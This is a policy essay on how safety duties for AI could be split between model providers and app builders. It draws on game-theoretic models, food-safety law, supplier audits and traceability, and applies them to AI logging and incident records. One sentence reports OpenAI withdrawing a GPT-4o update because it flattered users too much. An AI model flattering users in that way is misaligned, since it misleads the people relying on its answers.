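The game can represent this spillover because the provider's payoff is the sum of what it earns from each builder. Laufer and colleagues illustrate the spillover with three kinds of app under the same minimum safety requirement, and all three become less safe. Their example doesn't show what happens if the rule covers only one kind.

Suppose the provider supplies three apps like the one in the example. Without rules, it brings the model's safety to 0.75, since it profits from all three apps, and each builder adds 0.25 to reach 1. The regulator then sets a safety floor of 0.9 for the medical app only. The provider now does best by cutting its own work to 0.5. The medical app falls from 1 to 0.9, and the other two, which the rule doesn't cover, fall further, to 0.75.

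The effect shrinks as a provider gains customers. If it supplies a hundred equal apps and a rule covers one of them, the provider will cut its safety work by at most 1%, because deeper cuts would lose too much revenue from the other 99. OpenAI would have little reason to weaken a model because of a mild rule for hospital scribe apps. A rule that applied to most of its customers would be a greater concern.

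### Can the builder go elsewhere?

The provider can push the builder's payoff down to 0.0049 because the builder in the game has only one possible supplier. A second provider could offer the same deal with safety of 0.1 already built in. The builder would then earn 0.0929, and the new provider would make 0.235, more than either firm earned before the rule. The first provider would have to match the offer or lose the builder. Laufer and colleagues agree that competition between providers could plausibly reduce backfiring, though they leave the analysis to others.

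This kind of competition requires builders to know how safe each model is. Builders can find this out more easily than consumers can, since they can run tests and read published results. Builders must also expect to pay for any safety work the provider leaves undone, because a builder that plans to ignore the rule has no reason to pay extra for a safer model.

Non-compliance could make things considerably worse than the theorems suggest. The game assumes that penalties are strict enough to make everyone obey, but a builder whose payoff has fallen to 0.0049 has a strong motive to cheat. If it adds only the 0.25 of safety it would have chosen for itself, its payoff rises to 0.0625. The provider has already cut its own safety work to zero, so the app's safety ends up at 0.25, half the level with no rule. This happens only if the provider relies on the builder to follow a rule that nobody enforces.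 A provider that expected cheating would not have cut its work, because it would lose more revenue than it saved.

### What related games find

The regulation game developed from an earlier one without a regulator, described in *Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023). In this game, a provider and one or more builders agree on a revenue split and then invest in performance in turn. The builders fall into three groups. Contributors improve the model before selling it, free-riders sell it as it is, and abstainers stay out of the market.

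In that game the builder free-rides, and many builders of thin apps would fit that description. In the regulation game, every builder does some safety work, because the cost formula makes the first bit almost free. Real safety work often starts with a fixed expense, such as hiring someone to test the app, so a builder may do nothing unless a rule requires it. That is a good reason to keep a duty on builders, even if providers may respond by doing less.

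*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) studies a different choice, how much information, tooling and access a provider gives builders. More openness lowers a builder's cost of adapting the model, which encourages the builder to do more. A provider can thus influence a builder's effort without changing the model. This may matter for safety too, since a builder with good documentation can test an app more cheaply.

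*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) comes closest to a reply. It models several builders competing for the same customers and measures safety by the amount of safety training data behind a model. The provider's data help every builder, but less than a builder's own data would, because they fit its task less well. If the provider adds n examples and a builder adds k, the builder's effective total is k + n^ρ, where ρ is between 0 and 1. If ρ is 0.5, 10,000 of the provider's examples help as much as 100 of the builder's own.

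Tsoy finds that a safety floor for builders never leads the provider to do less, and that a floor below what builders would do anyway changes nothing. Tsoy attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues' result to their simple cost formula and to their not modelling competition and bargaining directly. The order of events probably matters as well. In Tsoy's game, the provider invests first and then negotiates a fee with each builder. If the provider has invested too little in safety, builders must spend more on their own safety work and will agree only to a lower fee, so the provider bears part of the cost of its cuts. In Laufer and colleagues' game, the firms have already fixed the split, and the builder cannot renegotiate it.

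Neither arrangement closely matches a small firm that rents a model at a posted price, since such a firm can switch providers but can't negotiate. A large customer that reviews a model before signing a contract looks more like Tsoy's builders, so a safety rule for that customer should be less likely to backfire.

The two games also give different results for rules that apply only to the provider. In the first game, the builder adds 0.25 whatever the provider does, so a provider floor of 0.5 raises the app's safety to 0.75. In Tsoy's game, builders cut back as the provider does more. A moderate floor therefore shifts work from the builders to the provider without making the apps safer, until the provider's contribution exceeds the total safety the builders wanted.

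Tsoy finds that the provider may do too little without rules. The provider's safety work benefits every builder, but the provider recovers only part of that benefit in fees. Together, the builders would be willing to pay for more safety work, but each negotiates separately, so none of them pays for it. Tsoy considers remedies including a subsidy for this work.

In this game, builders invest in safety partly to lower their accident costs and win customers from each other, which pushes safety above the level that would maximise the industry's profit. But competition also shrinks profits, and with them the return on safety. The reassuring result depends on builders losing out when accidents happen, through fines or damage to their reputation. If customers never learn of an accident and no court awards damages, Tsoy's builders have as little reason to invest as those in the other game, whose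 buyers don't pay for safety. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks, so the result doesn't extend to a model that could help someone build a weapon.

### Is there any evidence from real rules?

No study has measured whether a rule for app builders changed how much a provider spent on safety. Laufer and colleagues instead offer two comparisons from other industries.

One example is the early law of online speech in the United States. In the 1990s, a court found the online service Prodigy liable for a user's post because it moderated content, while another court had found CompuServe not liable because it didn't. Services therefore had a reason to stop moderating. Partly to address this problem, Congress passed Section 230, which shields internet services from liability as publishers. This history shows that a badly placed legal burden can discourage a precaution. But here the burden fell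 on the firm that took the precaution, whereas in the game it falls on that firm's customer.

The other comparison is Amazon's use of delivery contractors. Journalists documented fatal crashes involving these firms and the pressure Amazon's policies put on them. Amazon denies liability, saying the contractors are responsible. This is closer to the relationship between a provider and an app builder, since a powerful company sets the conditions and a weaker one has the duty. But it doesn't show that a minimum standard for contractors made deliveries more dangerous than no standard would have.

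## How does food law divide safety duties between suppliers and sellers?

Food law in Europe and the United States puts duties on suppliers as well as on the restaurants and shops that serve the public. Broadly, each business must control the hazards it can, so duties differ from firm to firm. US law also requires a manufacturer to warn its customer about a hazard it leaves in the food.

### Each business answers for its own stage

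*Regulation (EC) No 178/2002* (2002), the EU's general food law, covers every stage from the farm to the shop counter.

Article 14 bans the sale of unsafe food, which means food that is harmful to health or unfit to eat. Whether a food is unsafe depends partly on how people normally use it and on the information on its label, so a shop can sell raw chicken that would make people ill if they didn't cook it. If a food is meant for people with particular sensitivities, its safety also depends on how it affects them. Food that meets a specific EU safety standard is legally safe in the respects the standard covers, but the authorities can still remove it from sale if they suspect it is unsafe.

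Article 17 makes each business responsible for meeting the requirements that apply to its activities, in the operations it controls, and for verifying that it meets them. A flour mill must keep its flour clean but is not responsible for the bakery's ovens. Governments must inspect the businesses and set penalties.

Under Article 19, a business with reason to believe that its food is unsafe must immediately start withdrawing it from the market and tell the authorities, and sometimes it must recall the food from consumers. A shop whose work does not affect the food or its packaging has a narrower duty to take the product off sale, pass on information and cooperate with the manufacturer and the authorities.

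The regulation counts restaurants as retailers, but a restaurant that cooks food affects the food's safety, so it doesn't qualify for the narrower duty. A thin app is more like the restaurant than the shop, because the builder's instructions affect what users receive.

### How a factory controls a hazard

To meet duties like these, food businesses commonly use a method called hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP). Pillsbury, an American food company, developed it with NASA in the 1960s to make food safe for astronauts. A peanut butter factory might apply it as follows.

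1. Find the hazard. Raw peanuts can carry *Salmonella*, which survives for months in peanut butter.
2. Find the step where the factory can control it. Roasting kills the bacteria, and no later step does, so roasting is the critical control point.
3. Set a limit. Suppose tests on the factory's own roaster show that 20 minutes at 150°C is enough.
4. Monitor the step. A sensor logs the time and temperature of every batch.
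5. Decide in advance what to do if a batch misses the limit, such as roasting it again or destroying it.
6. Keep records, and have someone review them and check that the sensor is accurate.

The main US rule for food factories, usually called Part 117, builds on the same method. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces it, and its text is in eCFR's *Current Good Manufacturing Practice, Hazard Analysis, and Risk-Based Preventive Controls* (2015). A factory must write down its hazard analysis even if it finds no hazard that needs controlling. The rule also covers precautions outside the critical control points, such as cleaning, which matters for peanut butter because roasted peanuts can pick up *Salmonella* again from dirty equipment.

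Part 117 itself sets the limit for a few foods. Pickles and other foods that rely on acidity to stop bacteria growing must have a pH of 4.6 or below. For many other hazards, the factory chooses a limit and must have scientific or technical evidence that it works.

An app builder could follow the same steps. For a homework tutor, it might identify conversations about self-harm as a hazard, filter messages for them, set a limit on how many test conversations the filter can miss, and keep a log. The result would be less certain than in food processing. A roaster that reaches the right temperature will kill the bacteria in the next batch too, but a filter that passed last month's tests may miss the same message in new wording.

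### When the supplier controls the hazard

A company that fills baked crackers with peanut butter has no later step that would kill *Salmonella*, so it depends on its supplier's roasting. Part 117 requires the cracker maker to have a written programme for verifying that the supplier controls the hazard. The cracker maker must approve the supplier before buying, considering the supplier's procedures, test results and any FDA warnings. It must then keep checking, for instance by auditing the site, testing the peanut butter or reviewing the supplier's records.

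If the hazard could seriously injure or kill people, the standard check is an on-site audit before first use and at least once a year afterwards. A buyer can do less only if it explains in writing why that is adequate. FDA relaxed its requirements for on-site checks during the pandemic, but Garg Law (2026) reported in March that the relief would end on 16 June 2026.

A supplier cannot audit itself or decide which checks it needs. It may test its own batches and send the results to the buyer, who must review them. It may also provide an audit by a qualified outside auditor, whose pay cannot depend on the findings.

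Contracts can obstruct these checks. Many brands hire another company to manufacture their food, and that manufacturer must then verify the ingredient suppliers. Companies told FDA that they would have to rewrite contracts before brand owners could share supplier audits with these manufacturers. In *Current Good Manufacturing Practice and Preventive Controls, Foreign Supplier Verification Programs* (2022), FDA therefore continued a policy of not enforcing some of the manufacturer's duties when the brand owner does the work. A similar problem could arise in AI if a provider gave its test results to a cloud host under a confidentiality agreement that kept the host from sharing them with app builders.

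Supplier checks also depend on the buyer having some power over the supplier. A cracker company may be able to insist on visiting a peanut factory, but a tutoring app with 10,000 subscribers can't insist on inspecting OpenAI. But Part 117 lets many buyers rely on the same outside audit, which would suit AI better than thousands of separate inspections.

### Leaving the hazard to the customer

Sometimes a supplier's customer can control a hazard better than the supplier can. If a company chops raw peanuts and sells them to a factory that will roast them, requiring both companies to kill the same bacteria would be wasteful.

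Section 117.136 lets a peanut supplier leave control of *Salmonella* to its customer on two conditions. The supplier must state in the documents accompanying the peanuts that they are "not processed to control" the hazard. Each year, the customer must also promise in writing to control the hazard and must name the procedures it will use. By signing, the customer accepts legal responsibility for keeping the promise. If either company ends the arrangement, responsibility returns to the supplier.

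The promise depends on the customer. A customer exempt from this part of the rule promises to follow the food-safety requirements that do apply to it. A distributor that only resells the peanuts must pass on the warning and sell only to businesses that agree in writing to deal with the hazard or to get a similar promise from their own customers. A supplier of foods such as coffee and cocoa beans doesn't have to give a warning or get a promise if it documents that nobody could consume them without a suitable treatment.

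A warning is useful only if it makes clear what the customer has to do. Covington's *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on Disclosure Statement Provisions of Four FSMA Rules* (2016) summarises FDA's 2016 draft proposal on how specific a warning should be. A general term such as "microbial pathogens" would be enough for bacteria, but the supplier should name a chemical or physical hazard specifically, for example "aflatoxin", a poison from mould, or "stones". The distinction is sensible because roasting can kill many kinds of bacteria but won't remove a stone.

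FDA does not enforce the requirement for written promises. It first postponed the requirement by two years, to September 2018 at the earliest, according to its *Compliance Date Extensions and Clarifications for FSMA Final Rules*. In January 2018, after companies pointed out that a single distributor supplying restaurants, cafeterias and delicatessens might need hundreds or thousands of promises, FDA suspended enforcement until it could write a new rule. The 2022 guidance left the suspension in place, and by June 2026 FDA had still not amended section 117.136.

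FDA's list of guidance documents, which has entries up to August 2026, still includes the 2018 and 2022 policies. This is only weak evidence that they remain in force, because the list also includes the pandemic guidance on audits that FDA was due to withdraw in June. But without a new rule, there is no obvious reason for the suspension to have ended.

The supplier must still give the warning, and the customer must still obey the food-safety laws that apply to it. The table shows each party's duties in the peanut example.

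| Who controls the *Salmonella* | Supplier's duty | Buyer's duty |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier, which sells roasted peanut butter to a cracker maker | Control the hazard and keep records | Approve the supplier and verify its work |
| The buyer, which roasts raw peanuts | Warn that the peanuts are untreated | Control the hazard (and promise to, though FDA doesn't enforce this) |
| A later firm, which buys the raw peanuts from a distributor | Warn that the peanuts are untreated | Pass on the warning (the promise requires this, but FDA doesn't enforce it) |

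In each case, the firm that controls the hazard has the main duty and the other firm has a smaller one. This division doesn't prevent the free-riding in Laufer and colleagues' game, because section 117.136 lets a supplier leave work to its customer. The warning deals with a different failure, in which each firm assumes the other has dealt with the hazard and neither has.

A model provider could give the same kind of warning by stating, for example, that it had not tested a model in long conversations with children. The builder of a homework tutor would then know what to test. Providers could collect a promise in return more easily than food suppliers can, because builders already accept providers' terms online, but someone would still have to check whether builders kept the promise. The scheme would also miss hazards the provider doesn't know about. Part 117 covers only known or reasonably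 foreseeable hazards, and some AI hazards appear only after a builder combines the model with other components.

### Lighter rules for very small firms

Part 117 exempts very small businesses from its hazard-analysis and supplier-verification requirements. A business qualifies if its food sales averaged less than $1 million a year over three years, adjusted for inflation. Another exemption covers firms with food sales below $500,000 that sell mostly to consumers, or to restaurants and shops in the same state or within 275 miles. Exempt firms must still follow basic hygiene rules and some simpler requirements.

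The exemption also reduces the checks that exempt firms' customers must make. A manufacturer that buys from an exempt firm can replace the audit with written assurance each year that the firm qualifies for the exemption, and every two years that it complies with applicable food-safety rules.

A food business's sales are a reasonable guide to how many people it could harm, because every meal costs something to produce, but a free app can have a million users and no revenue. Even the invented homework tutors, which each take in $1.2 million a year, would be close to the $1 million threshold. An exemption for app builders would make more sense if it depended on the number of users and the seriousness of the hazard. Any exemption would also leave users more dependent on the provider's precautions, just as customers of an exempt bakery depend on the flour mill's.

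### The due-diligence defence

In the UK, a business can commit a food offence without intending to. The Caterer's *Due diligence* explains that a prosecutor need only prove that the business broke the rule. However, Section 21 of the *Food Safety Act 1990* gives the business a defence if it can prove that it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence to avoid the offence. Lyddon, writing for the trade publication just-food, traces the defence to public outcries over listeria in cheese, salmonella in eggs and botulism in yoghurt.

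As originally passed, the Act required different amounts of checking depending on the seller's role. A business that prepared or imported the food had to meet the general test. If someone else had caused the problem, a shop that sold another company's brand only had to show that it didn't know about the problem and couldn't reasonably have been expected to. A shop that sold the food under its own name also had to show that it had made reasonable checks or had reasonably relied on its supplier's checks.

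Under section 20 of the *Food Safety Act 1990*, a supplier whose act or failure causes a shop to commit an offence is also guilty of that offence. A court can convict the supplier even if nobody prosecutes the shop.

The treatment of own-brand goods is the most useful part of this scheme for AI. Most thin apps carry the builder's name rather than the provider's, and users may not know whose model they are using. Under the British approach, a builder that presents the product as its own would have to do some checking, but could rely on the provider's tests where reasonable. The drawback is that a firm may not find out whether it did enough until it is in court.

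### Retailers' own standards

Supermarkets that sold food under their own names had a strong reason to collect proof of their suppliers' precautions. Wheelock (1991), in *Initial Impact of the Food Safety Act*, called the due diligence defence the Act's significant innovation and linked the law to new quality-management systems and the growth of own-label products.

In 1998, the British Retail Consortium, a trade association, published a common standard for companies that made retailers' own-brand food. Under this standard, an independent firm audits the supplier's factory and issues a certificate that several retailers will accept. In 2000, food companies set up the Global Food Safety Initiative, which compares such standards so that suppliers need fewer separate audits. Walmart announced in 2008 that it would require many of its suppliers to have certificates under standards the initiative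 recognised.

These requirements come from contracts, so they can apply to a factory in a country where British inspectors have no authority. That matters because people abroad knew little about the due-diligence defence, a manager at an auditing company told Lyddon. A large customer can also demand more than the law requires, as a hospital might when it buys an AI app. But the supplier usually chooses and pays the auditor, who may hesitate to upset a regular client.

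### The Peanut Corporation of America

In 2008 and 2009, *Salmonella* in products from the Peanut Corporation of America made at least 714 people ill and may have contributed to nine deaths, according to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The company sold peanut butter and peanut paste to other food manufacturers, including Kellogg, which used the paste in crackers.

AIB International, an auditing firm, had rated the company's plant in Blakely, Georgia, "superior" in 2008. The peanut company paid for the audit and knew its date in advance. Kellogg relied on AIB's work instead of sending its own inspectors. After the outbreak, FDA found that the peanut company had shipped products even though its own tests had detected *Salmonella*. In 2015, a court sentenced the company's former chief executive, Stewart Parnell, to 28 years in prison.

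Nestlé had sent its own auditors to two of the company's plants, in 2002 and 2006, and both times decided not to buy from it. Those auditors worked for the firm that a bad ingredient would have harmed, whereas AIB worked for the firm it was inspecting. One case can't show that buyers' audits are generally better, however. No audit reliably protects against a supplier that hides its test results, though an auditor who insists on seeing those results is more likely to catch the supplier.

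The outbreak helped persuade Congress to pass the 2011 law that led to Part 117. Under that rule, a cracker maker would normally need an audit of its peanut supplier every year. But it could apparently rely on an audit that the supplier had commissioned, provided the auditor was qualified, had no conflict of interest that influenced the result, and was not paid more for a good result. An auditor who meets these conditions may still have an incentive to please the supplier in order to be hired again the next year. Model providers that choose and pay their own safety testers create the same incentive.

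### Have these rules reduced illness?

The most encouraging figures come from American meat and poultry. The US Department of Agriculture introduced HACCP in slaughterhouses and meat plants between 1997 and 2000, starting with the largest. CDC reported in 2005 that infections with *E. coli* O157, a dangerous strain often found in beef, fell by 42% between 1996–98 and 2004. *Campylobacter* infections fell by 31%, but *Salmonella* by only 8%.

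HACCP may well have contributed, but these figures can't show by how much. The same rule introduced *Salmonella* testing, so the two effects are hard to separate. The government had also banned *E. coli* O157 in raw minced beef in 1994, after a deadly outbreak, and the industry had other reasons to improve.

More recent figures are worse. Researchers from three US agencies found that *Campylobacter*, *Listeria* and toxin-producing *E. coli* infections had become more common and that *Salmonella* infections had not detectably changed, according to Food Safety Magazine. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the increases. The trend is also weak evidence about how well Part 117 works, because *Campylobacter* comes largely from poultry, which falls mainly under the Department of Agriculture's rules.

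Evidence on private audits is harder to interpret because well-run factories are probably more likely to seek certificates. Even if certified factories had lower contamination rates, that would not prove the audits were the cause. The peanut case shows that a highly rated factory can be dangerous, but not how often this happens.

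## Can a harm be traced back to its source, in food and in AI?

Audits and controls don't catch every bad batch of food. When one gets through, someone has to find out where it came from and who else received it. The ability to do both is called traceability, and food law requires businesses to keep records that make it possible.

### One step back, one step forward

Article 18 of Regulation (EC) No 178/2002, the EU's general food law, requires food businesses to know which businesses supplied their food and ingredients and which businesses they sold to. They must also have a system for giving this information to the authorities on request. According to the European Commission's *Safety requirements*, an importer has to know who exported the product from its country of origin, but a shop doesn't have to record which consumers bought what.

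Food can be traced to its source without any one business knowing the whole supply chain. If a biscuit makes a child ill, the shop can name the wholesaler, the wholesaler can name the bakery, and the bakery can name the flour mill. Investigators trace the chain by asking one business at a time, so a single business with poor records can stop the search.

Article 18 also doesn't expressly require a business to record which incoming batches went into which outgoing batches, although rules for particular foods can require more. A bakery that buys flour from three mills could name all three without knowing whose flour went into a particular biscuit.

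US law has long required similar records, but not from farms or restaurants. The Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration's Food Traceability Rule* (2026) describes pilot projects that tested such records. The Institute of Food Technologists, working with more than 100 organisations, tried to trace tomatoes and ingredients such as peanuts from several points of sale back to a common supplier. Records that covered only one step of the supply chain were not always enough. Firms also used different terms and kept their records in different ways.

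### The lot code

The US Food Traceability Rule would add a code that stays with the food. For lettuce, it would work as follows.

1. The business that first packs the lettuce gives the batch a lot code, which is a string of letters or numbers.
2. A distributor passes the code on with the shipment and may not replace it.
3. A processor that shreds or repacks the lettuce assigns a new code and keeps a record linking it to the old ones.
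4. The restaurant or shop records the code when the lettuce arrives.

In an outbreak, each business would have to send FDA its records as a sortable spreadsheet within 24 hours, unless FDA agreed to a longer time. If three restaurants with sick customers had all received the same lot, investigators could go straight to the packer without questioning every wholesaler in between. The third step deals with the bakery's problem by requiring the processor to connect what came in with what went out.

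The rule covers foods that often cause outbreaks, including leafy greens, some cheeses, eggs and nut butters. The FDA expected it to apply to about 484,000 premises in the United States, about 443,000 of them shops and restaurants. Shops and restaurants that sell no more than $250,000 of food a year are exempt.

### Six years from final rule to enforcement

FDA published the final rule in November 2022 and gave businesses until 20 January 2026 to comply. In March 2025 it announced that it wanted to extend the deadline by 30 months because businesses were struggling to get accurate information from one another. Congress then barred FDA from spending that year's funds on enforcing the rule before 20 July 2028. FDA's *FSMA Final Rule on Requirements for Additional Traceability Records for Certain Foods* describes the agency's extension only as a proposal, so the act of Congress, not the proposed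 extension, prevents enforcement.

Congress also told FDA to consider "additional flexibilities" for tracking lots. Congress wanted recommendations within 180 days, according to FDA (2026). A House committee asked for four pilot projects to test whether investigators could trace food without lot codes from restaurants, shops and warehouses.

One option is to let businesses estimate which lots they handled. A warehouse operator that knows which lots it held on Tuesday might infer which ones probably went to a particular shop. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that supporters at a public meeting in June expected large savings, while opponents warned that inferred data could widen recalls or delay the search for a contaminated product.

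As of early December 2026, no business has to follow FDA's Food Traceability Rule. FDA scheduled a second meeting for 6 November and is accepting written comments until 6 December (Marler, 2026, *The food Traceability Rule has been law since 2022*). It plans guidance that would exempt certain restaurants and other food businesses with revenue between $250,000 and $1 million (Beach, 2026, *FDA meeting seeks to gather input on exemptions from Food Traceability Rule*).

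Congress will make the next decision, and its temporary funding expires on 11 December. In *The Traceability Rule dies or lives on Dec. 11*, Marler (2026) urges Congress not to repeat the instruction about flexibility, arguing that the lot code is the only part of the rule that speeds up a trace. Marler is a lawyer for food poisoning victims and has an interest in good evidence against suppliers, but the pilot projects support the point that one-step records often fall short.

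### The infant formula recall

In late November 2025, Nestlé found cereulide at its factory in Nunspeet in the Netherlands. Cereulide is a bacterial toxin that causes vomiting and survives ordinary cooking. It came from arachidonic acid (ARA) oil, a source of fat that manufacturers add to infant formula. The Chinese supplier that made the oil also served other formula companies.

The timeline draws on Whitworth's *Infant formula contamination dates back to 2024* (2026), WHO's *International food safety event* (2026) and, for the January 2026 recalls, *Danone infant formula and follow-on formula recall* (2026) from FSAI, Ireland's food safety authority.

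| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Earliest known contaminated oil reaches a customer |
| Late November 2025 | Nestlé detects the toxin and blocks supplies |
| 10 December 2025 | First recall |
| 5 January 2026 | Nestlé starts recalling batches of its SMA formula |
| 7 January 2026 | WHO starts alerting countries outside the EU |
| 23 January 2026 | Danone recalls formula made in Ireland with the same oil |
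| 25 February 2026 | The count reaches 99 countries and territories that received affected products |

By late February, ten countries had reported 144 suspected and confirmed cases, but only Belgium's eight were confirmed by a laboratory. The total excludes parents' reports from Denmark and the Netherlands because they didn't meet the international case definition. Mild cases look like an ordinary stomach bug, so many probably went unreported.

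The records partly worked. Companies could name which batches to recall and which countries had received them. Tests on 65 batches of oil delivered between April 2023 and October 2025 showed when the contamination began and that it peaked in July 2025.

The supplier's side remained unclear. In January, the European Commission used an international network of food authorities to ask China where the contaminated oil had gone and what had caused the problem. By 13 March, WHO still had no root-cause analysis and no complete record of the oil's distribution. Other traders had resold the oil, which made the search harder.

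One-step records make this kind of gap likely. Nestlé knew who had sold it the oil and who had bought its formula. But only the supplier knew who else had bought the oil, and Article 18 doesn't apply to a factory in China. A company that finds a fault in a shared ingredient can't directly warn the supplier's other customers if it doesn't know who they are.

Better records also wouldn't have shortened the 13 months between the first contaminated delivery and Nestlé's discovery. Testing for cereulide is not routine, and lot codes help trace contamination only after someone has detected it.

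### The 2026 lettuce outbreak

In the American outbreak of *Cyclospora*, a parasite that causes diarrhoea, the first warning came from sick people. CDC's *Investigation Update* (2026) gives a final count of 12,883 confirmed illnesses in 21 states, including at least 570 hospitalisations and two deaths. Marler, whose firm represents many of the victims, puts the number of illnesses at more than 20,000.

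The official count is probably too low, since many people recover without being tested. But Marler's figure may include people whose illness had another source. CDC's *Surveillance of Cyclosporiasis* (2026) lists 13,895 confirmed domestic cases nationwide from May onwards and at least 10,455 others that might need investigation, and not all of these involved the lettuce.

The first illnesses began on 14 June. By 13 July, the CDC knew of more than 400 cases in four states. Officials in Michigan analysed the meals of 190 patients who had eaten at Taco Bell and found that 90% had eaten iceberg lettuce. By 16 July, the FDA had traced the restaurants' lettuce to one supplier, Taylor Farms de Mexico, which recalled all its iceberg lettuce from central Mexico the next day.

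Marler writes that the trace took weeks and that the records between packer and restaurant "likely" lacked a matching lot code. FDA's *Investigation of Multistate Outbreak of Cyclospora Illnesses* (2026) doesn't say when tracing began, so the length of the trace is hard to check. Some of the delay came from case reporting rather than records, because a case can take up to six weeks to reach CDC. Still, more than 1,000 infections occurred on the outbreak's peak day, so saving even a few days would have mattered. Beach's *Coalition wants Congress to rescind delay of food traceability rule* (2026) reports that in August a consumer coalition cited the outbreak when it asked Congress to end the delay to the rule.

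Taylor Farms' *Information Regarding Cyclospora and Recall* (2026) states that the company already follows the rule and can trace every product to its grower, ranch and lot. According to CIDRAP's *After withdrawing false-positive test, FDA says Taylor Farms lettuce still a focus* (2026), the company also said that FDA's trace pointed to one independent farm. It still recalled lettuce from the whole region as a precaution. Lot records allow a narrow recall, but a company that doesn't know the cause may recall more widely to be safe. The lettuce's destinations were less certain. FDA confirmed deliveries to 31 states and thought the lettuce might have gone on to six more states, as well as Washington DC and Puerto Rico.

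FDA closed its investigation on 2 October. Its inspectors found the parasite in a wastewater tank and a drainage ditch but could not tell how it got into the lettuce (Perrone, 2026, *Cyclospora found at Mexican farm linked to lettuce outbreak, FDA says*). Taylor Farms objects that the wastewater sample was taken more than three weeks after production stopped. A positive test on lettuce from the border turned out to be false. FDA had still identified the supplier, which was enough to get the lettuce off the market.

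### Why being traceable changes a supplier's incentives

Traceability can also affect how much care a supplier takes to prevent harm. *Traceability, Liability, and Incentives for Food Safety and Quality* (Pouliot and Sumner, 2008) presents a mathematical model of farms, the firms that market their produce, and consumers, in which either a farm or a marketing firm can make the food unsafe. In the model, better traceability raises the compensation each can expect to pay for its own failures, so both supply safer food.

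In an invented example, a farm can spend $10,000 a year on cleaner water, which cuts the chance of a contaminated harvest from 3% to 1%. A contaminated harvest does $1 million of harm, so the cleaner water prevents $20,000 of expected harm a year, twice what it costs.

If nobody can trace the harm to the farm, the farm saves nothing by preventing it. If victims can trace the harm and collect full compensation with probability q, the cleaner water saves the farm q × $20,000 on average. The farm will pay for it only if q is above 50%.

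Tracing a harm to a farm requires the victim to identify the seller and someone to connect the seller's food to the farm. If each step succeeds 70% of the time, the whole trace succeeds only 49% of the time, and the farm keeps its $10,000. Pouliot and Sumner likewise find that poor traceability between consumers and marketing firms weakens farms' incentives. They also find that food becomes less safe as the number of farms and marketing firms grows.

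By the same reasoning, an app builder that keeps no logs may weaken both its own incentives and the model provider's. The result depends on courts awarding damages and on firms being able to pay them. Liability also gives firms that expect to be at fault a motive to keep poor records, since their own logs could show that they caused the harm. This is an argument for making record-keeping a legal duty.

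### Which records could do this for AI?

Four kinds of record could together do most of the work.

| Record | What it shows | Rough equivalent in food |
|---|---|---|
| Model version identifier | The exact release of a model | Lot code |
| Request log | When the app called the model, what it sent and what came back | Factory batch record |
| AI bill of materials | The models, datasets and software in a product, and their suppliers | Ingredient list with suppliers' names |
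| Notice of a model change | What the provider altered, and when | Notice of a new recipe |

The AI bill of materials extends the software bill of materials, a list of the components in a program. Two common formats for such lists, CycloneDX and SPDX, have fields for AI models and datasets. If researchers discover a flaw in a model, a builder with an up-to-date list can check whether any of its products use that model. The list doesn't show which component produced a particular answer, so an investigator also needs the request log.

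A version identifier is a much coarser label than a lot code. One lot code might cover a day's packing of lettuce at one plant, while a single model version may serve millions of people for months. But investigators can rerun a stored model, whereas the lettuce that made someone ill is usually gone before anyone can test it.

### Following one harmful answer back

Suppose a 14-year-old asks an AI homework tutor how to lose weight quickly, and the tutor recommends a dangerous fast. The student follows the advice and ends up in hospital. Five weeks later, the parents send the app builder a screenshot.

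The builder first has to find the conversation. If it deletes chats after 30 days, perhaps to protect children's privacy, it may be unable to trace the harm any further. Even a saved chat may contain only what the student saw. To recreate the answer, the builder needs everything the app sent to the model, including the app's instructions at the time, the earlier messages and any documents the app added.

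Next, the builder has to work out which model replied. Some apps send easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model, or switch providers when one is overloaded. Unless the app logged which model it used each time, the builder may have several candidates.

Even the model's name may not show which version the student got. Providers often offer a general name that points to the latest version, as well as names for fixed versions. An app that uses the general name switches models whenever the provider releases a new version under that name, and the builder may not notice. If the log contains only the general name, the builder needs the provider's dated record of changes to identify the version. Using a fixed version avoids this problem, though the provider may still change the filters or server software around the model.

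The builder could ask the provider to check its logs, but after five weeks, OpenAI's logs for direct customers would normally have expired. If the builder rents the model through AWS, the provider can't see the logs there.

Even if every record has survived, the builder may send the same request to the same version and get a sensible answer. That proves little, because models usually generate text with some randomness. If the dangerous advice appears in one of every 200 attempts on average, 100 attempts would miss it about 61% of the time, and the builder would need about 600 to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Turning the randomness down doesn't solve this, because the student wasn't using that setting and answers can still vary with how the server groups requests.

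If the builder can reproduce the failure, it can repeat the test without its own instructions to the model. If the advice appears once in 200 attempts with the instructions and almost never without them, the instructions are probably at fault. If the two rates are similar, the model is probably at fault. The failure usually can't be traced further, to particular training data, but the provider can withdraw a faulty version without knowing why it fails, much as the FDA got the lettuce off the market.

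Some of these breaks would be easy to prevent. An app could give each answer a short code and store it with the time, the exact model version and the version of the builder's instructions. If the app displayed the code beside the answer, the parents' screenshot would include it. Like a lot code, this record would contain nothing about what the user did with the product, so the builder could keep it long after deleting the conversation. A leak of these records would also do far less damage than the leak of Chat & Ask AI's 300 million messages. The code wouldn't recover earlier messages or added documents, so it would help most with short exchanges.

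### Finding everyone else who was affected

A provider that runs a model on its own servers can replace a faulty version without a list of users. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the new version flattered users too much.

But replacing a model does not correct what it has already written. The NHS scribe that dropped the word "null" left a false diagnosis in a patient's record. If one faulty version of a model caused the error, a hospital would need a list of every note that version had written so that doctors could check them. The provider might know which app builders used the version, but it wouldn't know which patients' notes were affected, so the builder or the hospital would have to record the version with each note.

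Open-weight models are harder to trace forward, because no one has a complete list of the people who run copies. Some of them will have fine-tuned the model and released it under a new name, much as a processor might repack lettuce without recording the old lot code. Bills of materials would let each builder check its own product after a public warning, but only if the firm that renamed the model had disclosed its origin.

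### Logs and incident reports under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires some of these records, mainly for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment and credit scoring. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require app builders and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, which would be long enough for the parents' complaint. But an ordinary homework tutor probably isn't high-risk, although one that grades students may be.

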